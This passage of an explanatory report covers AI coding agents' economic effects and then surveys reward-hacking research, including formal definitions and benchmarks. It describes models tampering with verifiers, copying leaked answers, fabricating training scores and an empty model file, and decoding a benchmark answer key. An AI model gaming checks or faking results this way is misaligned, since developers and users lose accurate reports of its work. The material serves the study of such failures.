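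An earlier study found that older tools increased output only slightly. *Who is using AI to code?* trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python in over 30 million changes by 160,000 developers. The summary in *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the US but raised output by only 3.6%.

### How far firms have reorganised

The company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months to double its output, even though it had modern tools and a generous budget. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller effect was not statistically significant. Firms that depend on old systems may have to rebuild them before agents help much. He and colleagues note a similar pattern in computer investment between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only where firms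 also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

Most firms are at an early stage of using AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that eight in ten respondents think AI has improved their own productivity, but the share who say it has contributed to their organization's operating profit hardly changed from a year earlier. The survey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Twelve percent of respondents said their organizations were scaling up agents in IT, compared with 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

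This survey is a limited measure of the economy. Respondents give their impressions, and the profit question counts a firm that saved 0.1% the same as one that saved 20%, so the total effect could have grown even though the share stayed flat.

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI at all. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with no change to the question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. That is fairly quick for a business technology, but a firm can answer yes after a few employees start using a chatbot.

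### Whether young workers are losing jobs

If agents replace people, beginners may be affected first, because firms often give them small, well-defined tasks that are easy to check. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have been looking for this effect since their "Canaries in the Coal Mine" paper. Their August 2026 update finds no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

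Remote work is a rival explanation for the decline among young workers in AI-exposed jobs. People can do many of these jobs from home, and beginners learn less from colleagues they seldom meet, so firms that moved to remote work may have had less reason to hire beginners, regardless of AI. The original 2025 paper tested this by leaving out occupations suited to remote work, and the decline remained. Remote work is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, but exposure to AI isn't random, and exposed occupations may differ from others in other ways.

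Employers may also have more trouble telling which beginners are good, because AI lets almost anyone produce an application or work sample that looks competent. This would reduce hiring even at firms where agents did none of the beginners' work.

It isn't clear that AI helps experienced staff become more productive than it helps others. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Managers gained the most, about 86%, and many of them had previously written little code. Their gains could reduce the work available to beginners, even if AI makes beginners more productive too.

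### How bottlenecks limit growth

Computer engineers have a formula, Amdahl's law, for the effect of speeding up only part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Here s is the share of the original work that gets faster, and g is how many times faster it gets. If agents do half of a job ten times faster, that half takes a tenth of its former time, while the other half takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.05 + 0.5, or 55%, of its original time, which is an overall speed-up of 1.82 times.

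| Share of work sped up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

The results from GitHub fit this pattern. A 180% increase in coding means g is 2.8, and a 30% increase in releases then implies that s is about 36%. If those proportions held, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%. For releases to grow more, agents would also have to take over work such as deciding what to build, testing it with users and coordinating with other teams.

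The formula allows for large gains across a whole economy, but only with a lot of automation. If agents made 20% of all work ten times faster over a decade, output would grow by an extra 2% a year, which is a normal total growth rate for a rich country. Doing the same for half of all work would add 6.2% a year.

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a far smaller effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), with AI raising productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI in about 4.6% of tasks and would save about 14% of the cost of each. The formula gives almost the same answer for those inputs, so the disagreement is mainly about how much work agents will do and how much they will save. His estimate predates agents that can work alone for hours.

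Growth could also be slower than the formula predicts for a given amount of sped-up work. The formula assumes that people use the time they save to produce something valuable, but in the app stores, more apps did not lead to more use. Checking agents' work also creates new work.

Economists who expect much faster growth usually argue that s won't stay fixed. High profits in one part of the economy pay for attempts to automate the next bottleneck, and higher output pays for more chips and data. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* points out that the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. It argues that the result depends on whether AI's contribution to its own improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

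### When agents work on AI research

A better agent working in AI research could help produce an even better agent, so the gains might compound, whereas a more productive worker in most industries makes more of the same product. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had almost no room left to improve on the test.

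Anthropic has also tried to measure the share of its research that agents do. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index with a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" (AL4) means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5.

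These percentages don't measure how much faster the research went. If they were shares of working time, making the 26% instant would make the research 1.35 times as fast overall, while doing 90% of the work twice as fast would make it 1.82 times as fast. Anthropic also built the index from its internal messages and documents and used its own models to rate them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey on AI research provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the wording of the questions. METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

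Human review may already be limiting the gains. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, people's ability to review it became the constraint at Anthropic.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when improvement would sustain itself, meaning that it would speed up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to train a model of a given capability. Progress sustains itself if:

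(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The return to research is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that results from 1% growth in research effort. It is normally too low for an industry's growth to sustain itself, because new ideas get harder to find. The other two terms measure how much agents improve when algorithms improve, and how much research increases when agents improve.

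From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product reaches 1 if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which puts the product at about 0.6. At that level, an initial improvement of 1 would lead to another 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on, for a total of 2.5. Acceleration would sustain itself only if the product were 1 or more, in which case the total would have no limit.

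The 9% and 15% are both very uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves across the whole training process include 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. The calculation uses the logarithms of these rates, and the logarithm of 10 is almost twice that of 3.5, so choosing a different estimate could move the threshold by more than the gap between 9% and 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the effect of capability on research has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

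The supply of chips for experiments could be one bottleneck. According to an estimate the paper cites, OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. An agent with more ideas would still have to wait for computers to test them, although an agent that judged ideas better would need fewer tests.

Agents may also improve only some parts of training. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and agents make one of them ten times more efficient. Total efficiency improves by a factor of 1.82, as in the bottleneck example, and further work on the same process can add very little. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Growth spurts are most likely in the parts that are easiest to check, such as making existing software run faster, which are also the parts where reinforcement learning has the clearest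 reward.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the low branches can fill baskets quickly at first, but someone still needs a ladder to pick the rest. The small gains that agents made in METR's NanoGPT speedrun experiment are consistent with this model. According to The Decoder, volunteers made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and two of the leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

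Even if AI research accelerated, the effects might not spread quickly to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help in many kinds of work. Agents could become superhuman at optimising code while a shortage of good training data held them back in law or management. Their gains in mathematics and programming would still be valuable, but the economy as a whole would not accelerate at the same rate.

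### Who would receive the income

Wages could fall as a share of income even if total income grew. Whether they do depends largely on how easily agents can replace people, which the elasticity of substitution measures. In a standard model with elasticity σ, multiplying the effective amount of capital per worker by x multiplies the ratio of capital's income to labour's income by:

x^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose workers receive 60% of income and the owners of capital, which includes AI systems, receive 40%. The effect of doubling effective capital depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is 2, agents can easily replace people, and labour's share falls to about 51%. A tenfold increase instead would cut it to 32%. If σ is 0.5, doubling capital raises labour's share to 75%, because human work becomes scarce and is hard to replace.

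Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 in software, which by itself suggests that workers would receive a growing share. But that estimate is for tools that still needed people for much of the job. If agents learned to do the remaining work, the elasticity would rise and workers' share could fall instead.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can fully replace human labour, most income will go to the owners of capital, and inequality will keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily across borders. A country that did this alone would risk driving investment elsewhere.

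Competition among developers could pass much of the benefit to customers. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value across the low and middle price ranges, so the developer of an ordinary agent may not be able to charge much more than the agent costs to run. The best results still came mostly from closed models, whose owners have more power over prices. If computing power remains scarce, the owners of chips and data centres could collect the profits that agent developers lose to competition.

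Wages can rise even if labour's share of total income falls. If total income tripled while labour's share halved from 60% to 30%, workers as a group would receive 50% more. But some workers could still lose a lot of income. A translator whose work an agent now does for a few dollars gains little from higher pay for electricians, and someone who owns no stock receives none of the increase in profits unless a government redistributes it.

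## What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well but doesn't do what the designers or users intended. An agent's failures cost a firm most when they pass its checks, and training can teach an agent to fail this way. An agent that leaves a bug in place and fails the tests isn't reward hacking, because it scores badly, and neither is one that fixes the bug in an unexpected way, because it has done its job. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished human experts, but it wasn't reward hacking because it helped to win the game, which was the whole objective.

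Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected about 60 early examples of the same behaviour, which they call "specification gaming" (*Specification gaming*, 2020). In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so it went round in circles hitting the same ones and never finished the race. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding.

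These results are bad only for someone who wanted a stack of blocks; someone testing a learning algorithm would call them good, because the algorithm found a way to raise the reward. Krakovna and colleagues put such solutions on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's move and say there is no objective way to separate the clever ones from the undesirable ones.

### How it differs from other failures

Reward tampering is reward hacking that alters the checker or the reward itself. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes notes in which an OpenAI model, during training, planned to make a verification function always return true. The robot arm, by contrast, found an easy way to earn its reward without changing it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) think the boundary between these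 two kinds of hacking is imprecise, because a reward that accounted for the effects of tampering could in principle penalise it.

Flattery is also reward hacking, but it exploits a person's judgement rather than the checker. A chatbot might praise a weak business plan because raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, even though the user wanted an honest opinion. An agent can also mislead a human judge without flattery. In one of DeepMind's examples, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and a ball, so the person watching thought it had grasped the ball.

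A model has a wrongly generalised goal when it learns something that coincided with the intended objective only during training. The reward itself may be good. Rogero cites a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero calls this reward hacking. That label fits the model's behaviour on the training data, where the shortcut raised its score, but not on the unfamiliar scans, where the shortcut stopped working.

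Honest errors and incompetence usually lower the reward too. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds that produce two scores, the reward the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. GPT-5-mini made an honest error in a world where the two scores are identical, moving towards a lava tile because it wrongly reasoned that it had lined up with the safe gap. GPT-4.1-mini did badly on both scores in a version of the boat race, with about −19 out of a possible 50 on the visible reward and about −14 out of a possible 45 or so on the hidden one.

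GPT-5-mini's behaviour in the boat race is harder to classify. It stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, which Çağatan and Zhao present as reward hacking. But this earned it a visible reward of only 9.4, while a Qwen reasoning model that completed the laps earned 24.1. The loop was unintended, but it raised GPT-5-mini's reward only if the model would have earned less by trying to race.

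The researchers also hadn't told the models what the goal was, and it seems unfair to accuse an agent of defeating an intention that nobody stated. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether this mattered by telling another Qwen model to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so not knowing the goal had been much of the problem. The reasoning model still scored far higher (48.4) without being told the goal.

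A high hidden score can also be misleading. In a test of whether agents accept being switched off, the Qwen reasoning model got an excellent score because it mistook the "interrupt" square for an item to collect.

### When a reward is safe to raise

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Call the reward used in training the proxy, and call a perfect measure of the intended objective the true reward. J(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

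J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and training can raise it without risk of lowering the true reward.

The paper's main theorem shows that unhackable proxies are rare. In any environment with a finite number of states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over all policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

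The simplest case has two actions. Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug or write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Its policy is a single number p, the probability that it fixes the bug. A real fix has a true reward of 1 and the fake has a true reward of 0, so the average true reward is p. If the proxy pays x for the fix and y for the fake, its average is

J_proxy = y + p(x − y)

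This is a straight line, so if x is greater than y, the only way to raise the proxy is to raise p, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. If x equals y, as it does when both kinds of code pass the tests, the proxy is flat. That makes it technically unhackable, but it also gives the agent no reason to fix the bug. If x is less than y, raising the proxy always lowers the true reward. This could happen if the reward included a bonus for speed, with the fix earning 0.9 and the fake earning 1. Training would then move p from 1 towards 0. By the time p reached 0, the proxy would have risen by 0.1 and all of the true reward would be lost.

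With two actions, a proxy only has to get one comparison right. With three, it also has to get the relative sizes right. Suppose the agent can fix the bug fully, fix it partly or do nothing, and the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. A proxy that pays 1, 0.6 and 0 puts the three actions in the right order, but it is still hackable:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full fix 55% of the time, otherwise nothing | 0.55 | 0.55 |
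| Partial fix every time | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Changing from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, because the proxy overpays slightly for partial fixes.

Safe proxies are easier to find if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. But language models sample their actions at random, so the stricter result applies to them.

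The theorem doesn't imply that hacking will happen. In the three-action example, training that maximized the proxy would produce a full fix every time, which is also the best result by the true reward. The definition also counts cases that training would almost never reach. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent that solves climate change while it is supposed to be learning to wash dishes. The agent would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. They call their definition "arguably too strict".

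### A definition based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that earlier definitions of reward hacking don't say how bad the result has to be or what makes a proxy reasonable. If a designer accidentally rewarded the opposite of the intended objective, training would make things worse, but it would be odd to say that the agent had hacked a good measure.

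Laidlaw and colleagues fill both gaps by comparing the agent with a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving or the way a language model answers before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy does worse than the base policy:

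J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

One test is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars can influence everyone else. The intended objective is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. This is a reasonable proxy when people drive normally, because higher speeds then go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, which raised the average even though the cars on the ramps didn't move. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to −57,400.

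This definition is more practical than the one by Skalse and colleagues, but it can miss a lot of cheating. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training while its true reward stayed close to zero. The paper calls this reward hacking, but it doesn't meet the definition if the model ended no worse than it began. An agent that started out fixing 30% of bugs and ended up fixing 40% and faking fixes for another 29% wouldn't meet it either.

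*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) avoids the problem by judging each answer separately. It defines a hack as any incorrect answer that the checker accepts, so 29% of that agent's attempts would be hacks. The two definitions are useful for different decisions. A developer choosing between the trained model and the old one needs to know which produces more good work, while a customer needs to know which results to distrust.

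Judging each answer requires knowing which ones are correct, and if a program could determine that, developers would use it as the checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that the true reward for a single attempt is usually unavailable, so most researchers infer hacking from other evidence. For example, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training checker's verdicts with the unanimous verdicts of three stronger models. It treats this panel as more reliable than the checker but not infallible.

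### How too much optimisation makes things worse

The general problem is older than AI. Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Other writers later gave the law this general form.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to serve as proxies.

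The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, the selected answers become less like the model's typical ones. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, d, as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. They found that the true reward followed the formula

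true reward = d(a − bd)

Here a sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10, while the proxy score keeps rising as d increases. At d = 10 the selected answers are no better than the model's ordinary ones, and beyond that they are worse.

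These values only illustrate the shape. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question, while the largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it on the larger range, where it held up well. For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better:

true reward = d(a − b log d)

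Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further for the same gain, so a given distance represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the true reward eventually falls. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. We should then expect an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy to be one point above average on the true reward. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but picking higher-scoring answers still raises the true reward. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long if longer answers were generally better in its training data.

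Bigger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. Increasing the size of the model being trained did not make the problem worse, though the paper compared only two sizes. The paper also warned that the formulas might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate a proxy. Because another model's scores stood in for the true reward, the experiments didn't measure how far those scores differed from what people want.

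Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the preference data matters. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, d²))

The gain therefore grows in proportion to d up to a limit set by the number of comparisons. Beyond that limit, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks a decline. Increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to 1 million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only 41%. The formula fitted well in tests where a much larger model (70 billion parameters) stood in for human judgement, but those tests still covered only single answers to chat prompts.

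A rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so using it to choose among them does no harm.

### What changed with reasoning models

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't seem to show how reliable it will be when a model is training against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a score with judges that answer immediately, using creative writing as the task and a larger model's preferences as the reference. The judges that reasoned agreed with the reference more often, but the judges that answered immediately trained better writers in seven of eight comparisons. A follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

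Models trained to reason with verifiable rewards can also find shortcuts that pass the checker without doing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gave models examples of trains and asked for a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Reasoning models such as GPT-5 often listed which trains went east instead. The list passed because the checker only tested whether the output gave the right direction for each train. Older models without this kind of training, such as GPT-4o, didn't do this. In experiments, training with the weak checker produced the shortcut, and training with a stricter one that accepted real rules but rejected lists eliminated it.

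The direction of a checker's mistakes also matters, because wrongly accepting bad work teaches the agent to produce more of it, while wrongly rejecting good work slows learning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares training on exact rewards with training on rewards from deliberately damaged checkers. A checker that was too willing to accept answers reduced the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, and a second checker with the same bias did even more harm.

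### Three hard cases

Suppose a shop's written rules give a discount on orders of £50 or more, but a unit test expects no discount at exactly £50. An agent notices the contradiction and writes code that satisfies the test. If the user wants the shop's rules followed, this is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a prompt in which the model's only goal is to pass the grading script and the task description is merely a guide. Under that prompt, the same code is not reward hacking, because it does what the user asked. If the instructions are unclear, the agent can satisfy the test and report the conflict so that the user can decide.

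An agent that didn't notice the contradiction might write identical code and get the same reward. If this happens once, it is only a mistake. But if training makes it more common because the code passes, the agent has learned a habit that scores well and fails the user. So an agent can reward hack without noticing the contradiction. Whether it notices does affect the remedy, because an agent that recognises a bad test can be asked to report it. If the agent doesn't recognise the problem, someone has to fix the test.

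Whether finding a published solution online is reward hacking, when no rule forbids it, depends even more on whose intention counts. A customer who wants a bug fixed gets full value from a fix that somebody else wrote, and most programmers would look for one. But a researcher measuring whether the agent can debug code learns nothing from it, and a developer who rewards it while training the agent to debug will teach the agent to search instead. Rogero reports that in a review by the software company Cursor, an AI auditor judged that 63% of one model's successful attempts at a coding benchmark had retrieved a known solution. Those successes overstate the model's debugging skill.

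An action can be reward hacking even if no rule forbids it, because designers often don't think of everything they would want to forbid. How the agent got the answer can be better evidence. Rogero describes two runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answer key online and decoded it. Sixteen other attempts failed. An agent that has identified the test and decoded its answers has good reason to think the evaluator wanted something else, unlike one that searched for an error message and found a fix.

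One strange case is a series of OpenAI models that kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

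The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where that reward didn't apply. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused some of the model's answers as examples in later training. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too. An instruction that OpenAI added to its coding tool begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

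Rogero counts this as reward hacking, though OpenAI's account doesn't use the term. Within the Nerdy personality, it fits the basic definition, because OpenAI wanted playfulness and the model learned a verbal tic that scored as playfulness. Nothing suggests that the model knew this or was trying to please a checker. The spread to other answers is better described as a wrongly generalised habit, since the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality. It probably wouldn't count under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues either, because a few mentions of goblins, which some users may even have liked, are unlikely to have made the model less useful than before training.

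## Whether reward hacking grows with capability

The claim that reward hacking grows with capability can mean that more capable models hack more often, that they use more elaborate exploits, or that their hacking does more damage. A model could hack less often than its predecessor and still do more harm, because people trust it with bigger jobs.

Reward hacking could become more frequent as agents improve, because a better agent is better at finding whatever scores well, including flaws in the checker. Longer reinforcement learning also gives it more chances to be rewarded for using those flaws. Hacking could become more elaborate too, because some exploits take many difficult steps that a weak agent can't carry out. The damage could grow because firms give better agents larger tasks and wider access, and because people find the agents' work harder to check. The most obvious objection is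 that hacking could become less frequent, since an agent that can do a job properly has less need to cheat.

### Why the rate can rise or fall

Suppose an agent hacks only when it can't do a task honestly. Then

rate = (1 − s) × f × u

In this table, s is the share of tasks the agent can do honestly, f is the chance that it finds an exploit on a task it can't do, and u is the chance that it is willing to use an exploit it has found. All the numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that every exploit passes the checker.

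| Agent | s | f | u | Attempts that are hacks | Passing results that are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4% | 17% |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% | 23% |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
| Strong, on harder tasks | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 33% | 53% |

The rate rises and then falls even though all the agents are equally willing to cheat, because the weak agent rarely finds an exploit and the strong one can usually do the task without one. But if a firm responds to the strong agent's success by giving it harder work, more than half of the results that pass will be fake.

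Real agents also hack when they could have done the task honestly, because the exploit is quicker. If the strong agent did this on 10% of the tasks where it had both options, its hacking rate on the easier tasks would rise by 9 percentage points (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1), from 2% to 11%.

Developers can change u through training without making a model more or less capable. Comparing a strong model from one company with a weak model from another therefore doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

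### Thirteen models on the same tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on work such as searching logs, building data pipelines and speeding up code. Every task had an honest solution, but also shortcuts of the kind test designers often leave by accident. The instructions didn't mention cheating. One program recomputed the answers where the agent couldn't reach it, and another searched the record of each run for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and a hack. Thaman sorted the exploits into six categories.

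| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes the answer from nearby data that isn't part of the task |
| Tampering | Changes the code or settings that measure its work |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps or fakes their output |
| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a weak format check or a self-reported figure without doing the work |
| Special-casing | Writes a solution that handles only the visible tests |
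| Denial of evaluation | Crashes or stalls the grader to avoid a bad score |

In one case of leakage, OpenAI's o3 had to find records in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. Instead, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, noticed a file the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the answer from it in two calls. When Thaman removed that file, o3 solved the task honestly, so it hadn't needed to cheat.

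In a case of sequence manipulation, DeepSeek's R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model in five steps. It read the checking program, saw that it only looked for three numerical scores and a model file, then made up plausible scores and saved an empty file. In its written reasoning, R1-Zero described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, and in many of these rationales the model described the exploit as ordinary efficiency.

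Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. This table shows eight of the 13 models, in order of how many standard tasks they completed.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
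| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 were almost equally good at the tasks, but one never hacked and the other hacked about one time in eight. Across all 13 models, the correlation between completing tasks and exploiting them is about 0.26, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

The lowest rates are rough and are more safely read as close to zero. Thaman's description implies about 275 scored results per model, so a rate of 0.6% is about two exploits. But the breakdown by task type shows V3 exploiting all four types, which would take at least four exploits.

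### Harder tasks bring more hacking

The harder versions of Thaman's tasks had more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but the same shortcuts. An honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models hacked more on these versions. The increase was too small to be convincing by itself for the models that hacked least, but 13 increases out of 13 are unlikely to be due to chance. The formula predicts this result when s falls and the other two terms stay the same.

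Hacking also became more common when Thaman joined tasks into a chain, and it rose sharply at the fifth step. Before that step, agents could check their own intermediate results. The fifth step was the first that the grader scored on hidden data, so an agent couldn't know whether honest work would pass. Thaman thinks this uncertainty made shortcuts more attractive.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in games. The researchers gave models puzzles such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a secret word, along with a simulated file system. Some files contained the solution or a copy of the game's code with a deliberate bug. Because the researchers knew exactly which actions would count as hacks, they could record hacking without relying on a judge.

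Most models hacked more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. In one two-guess game, a model read the code and noticed that if it guessed a single letter, the game would fill in the rest of the guess with letters from the secret word. It planned to use this bug, then found a file with the answer and used that instead.

By contrast, models hacked less when the researchers made the exploit harder by burying the answer among other folders or encrypting it. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 took the answer every time when the instructions said where it was, but never when they had to look for it. A better model finds it easier both to solve the puzzle and to find the hidden file, and these results separate the effects of the two on hacking.

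Roth and colleagues also ranked 12 models on a wider set of games. The average hack rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation between a model's hack rate and the share of games it won without hacking is about 0.33, but only 0.08 if the weakest model, Gemma 4, is excluded. A model's behaviour with one exploit did not predict its behaviour with another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of runs where it could, but read hidden solutions in only 10%.

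### What reasoning training changes

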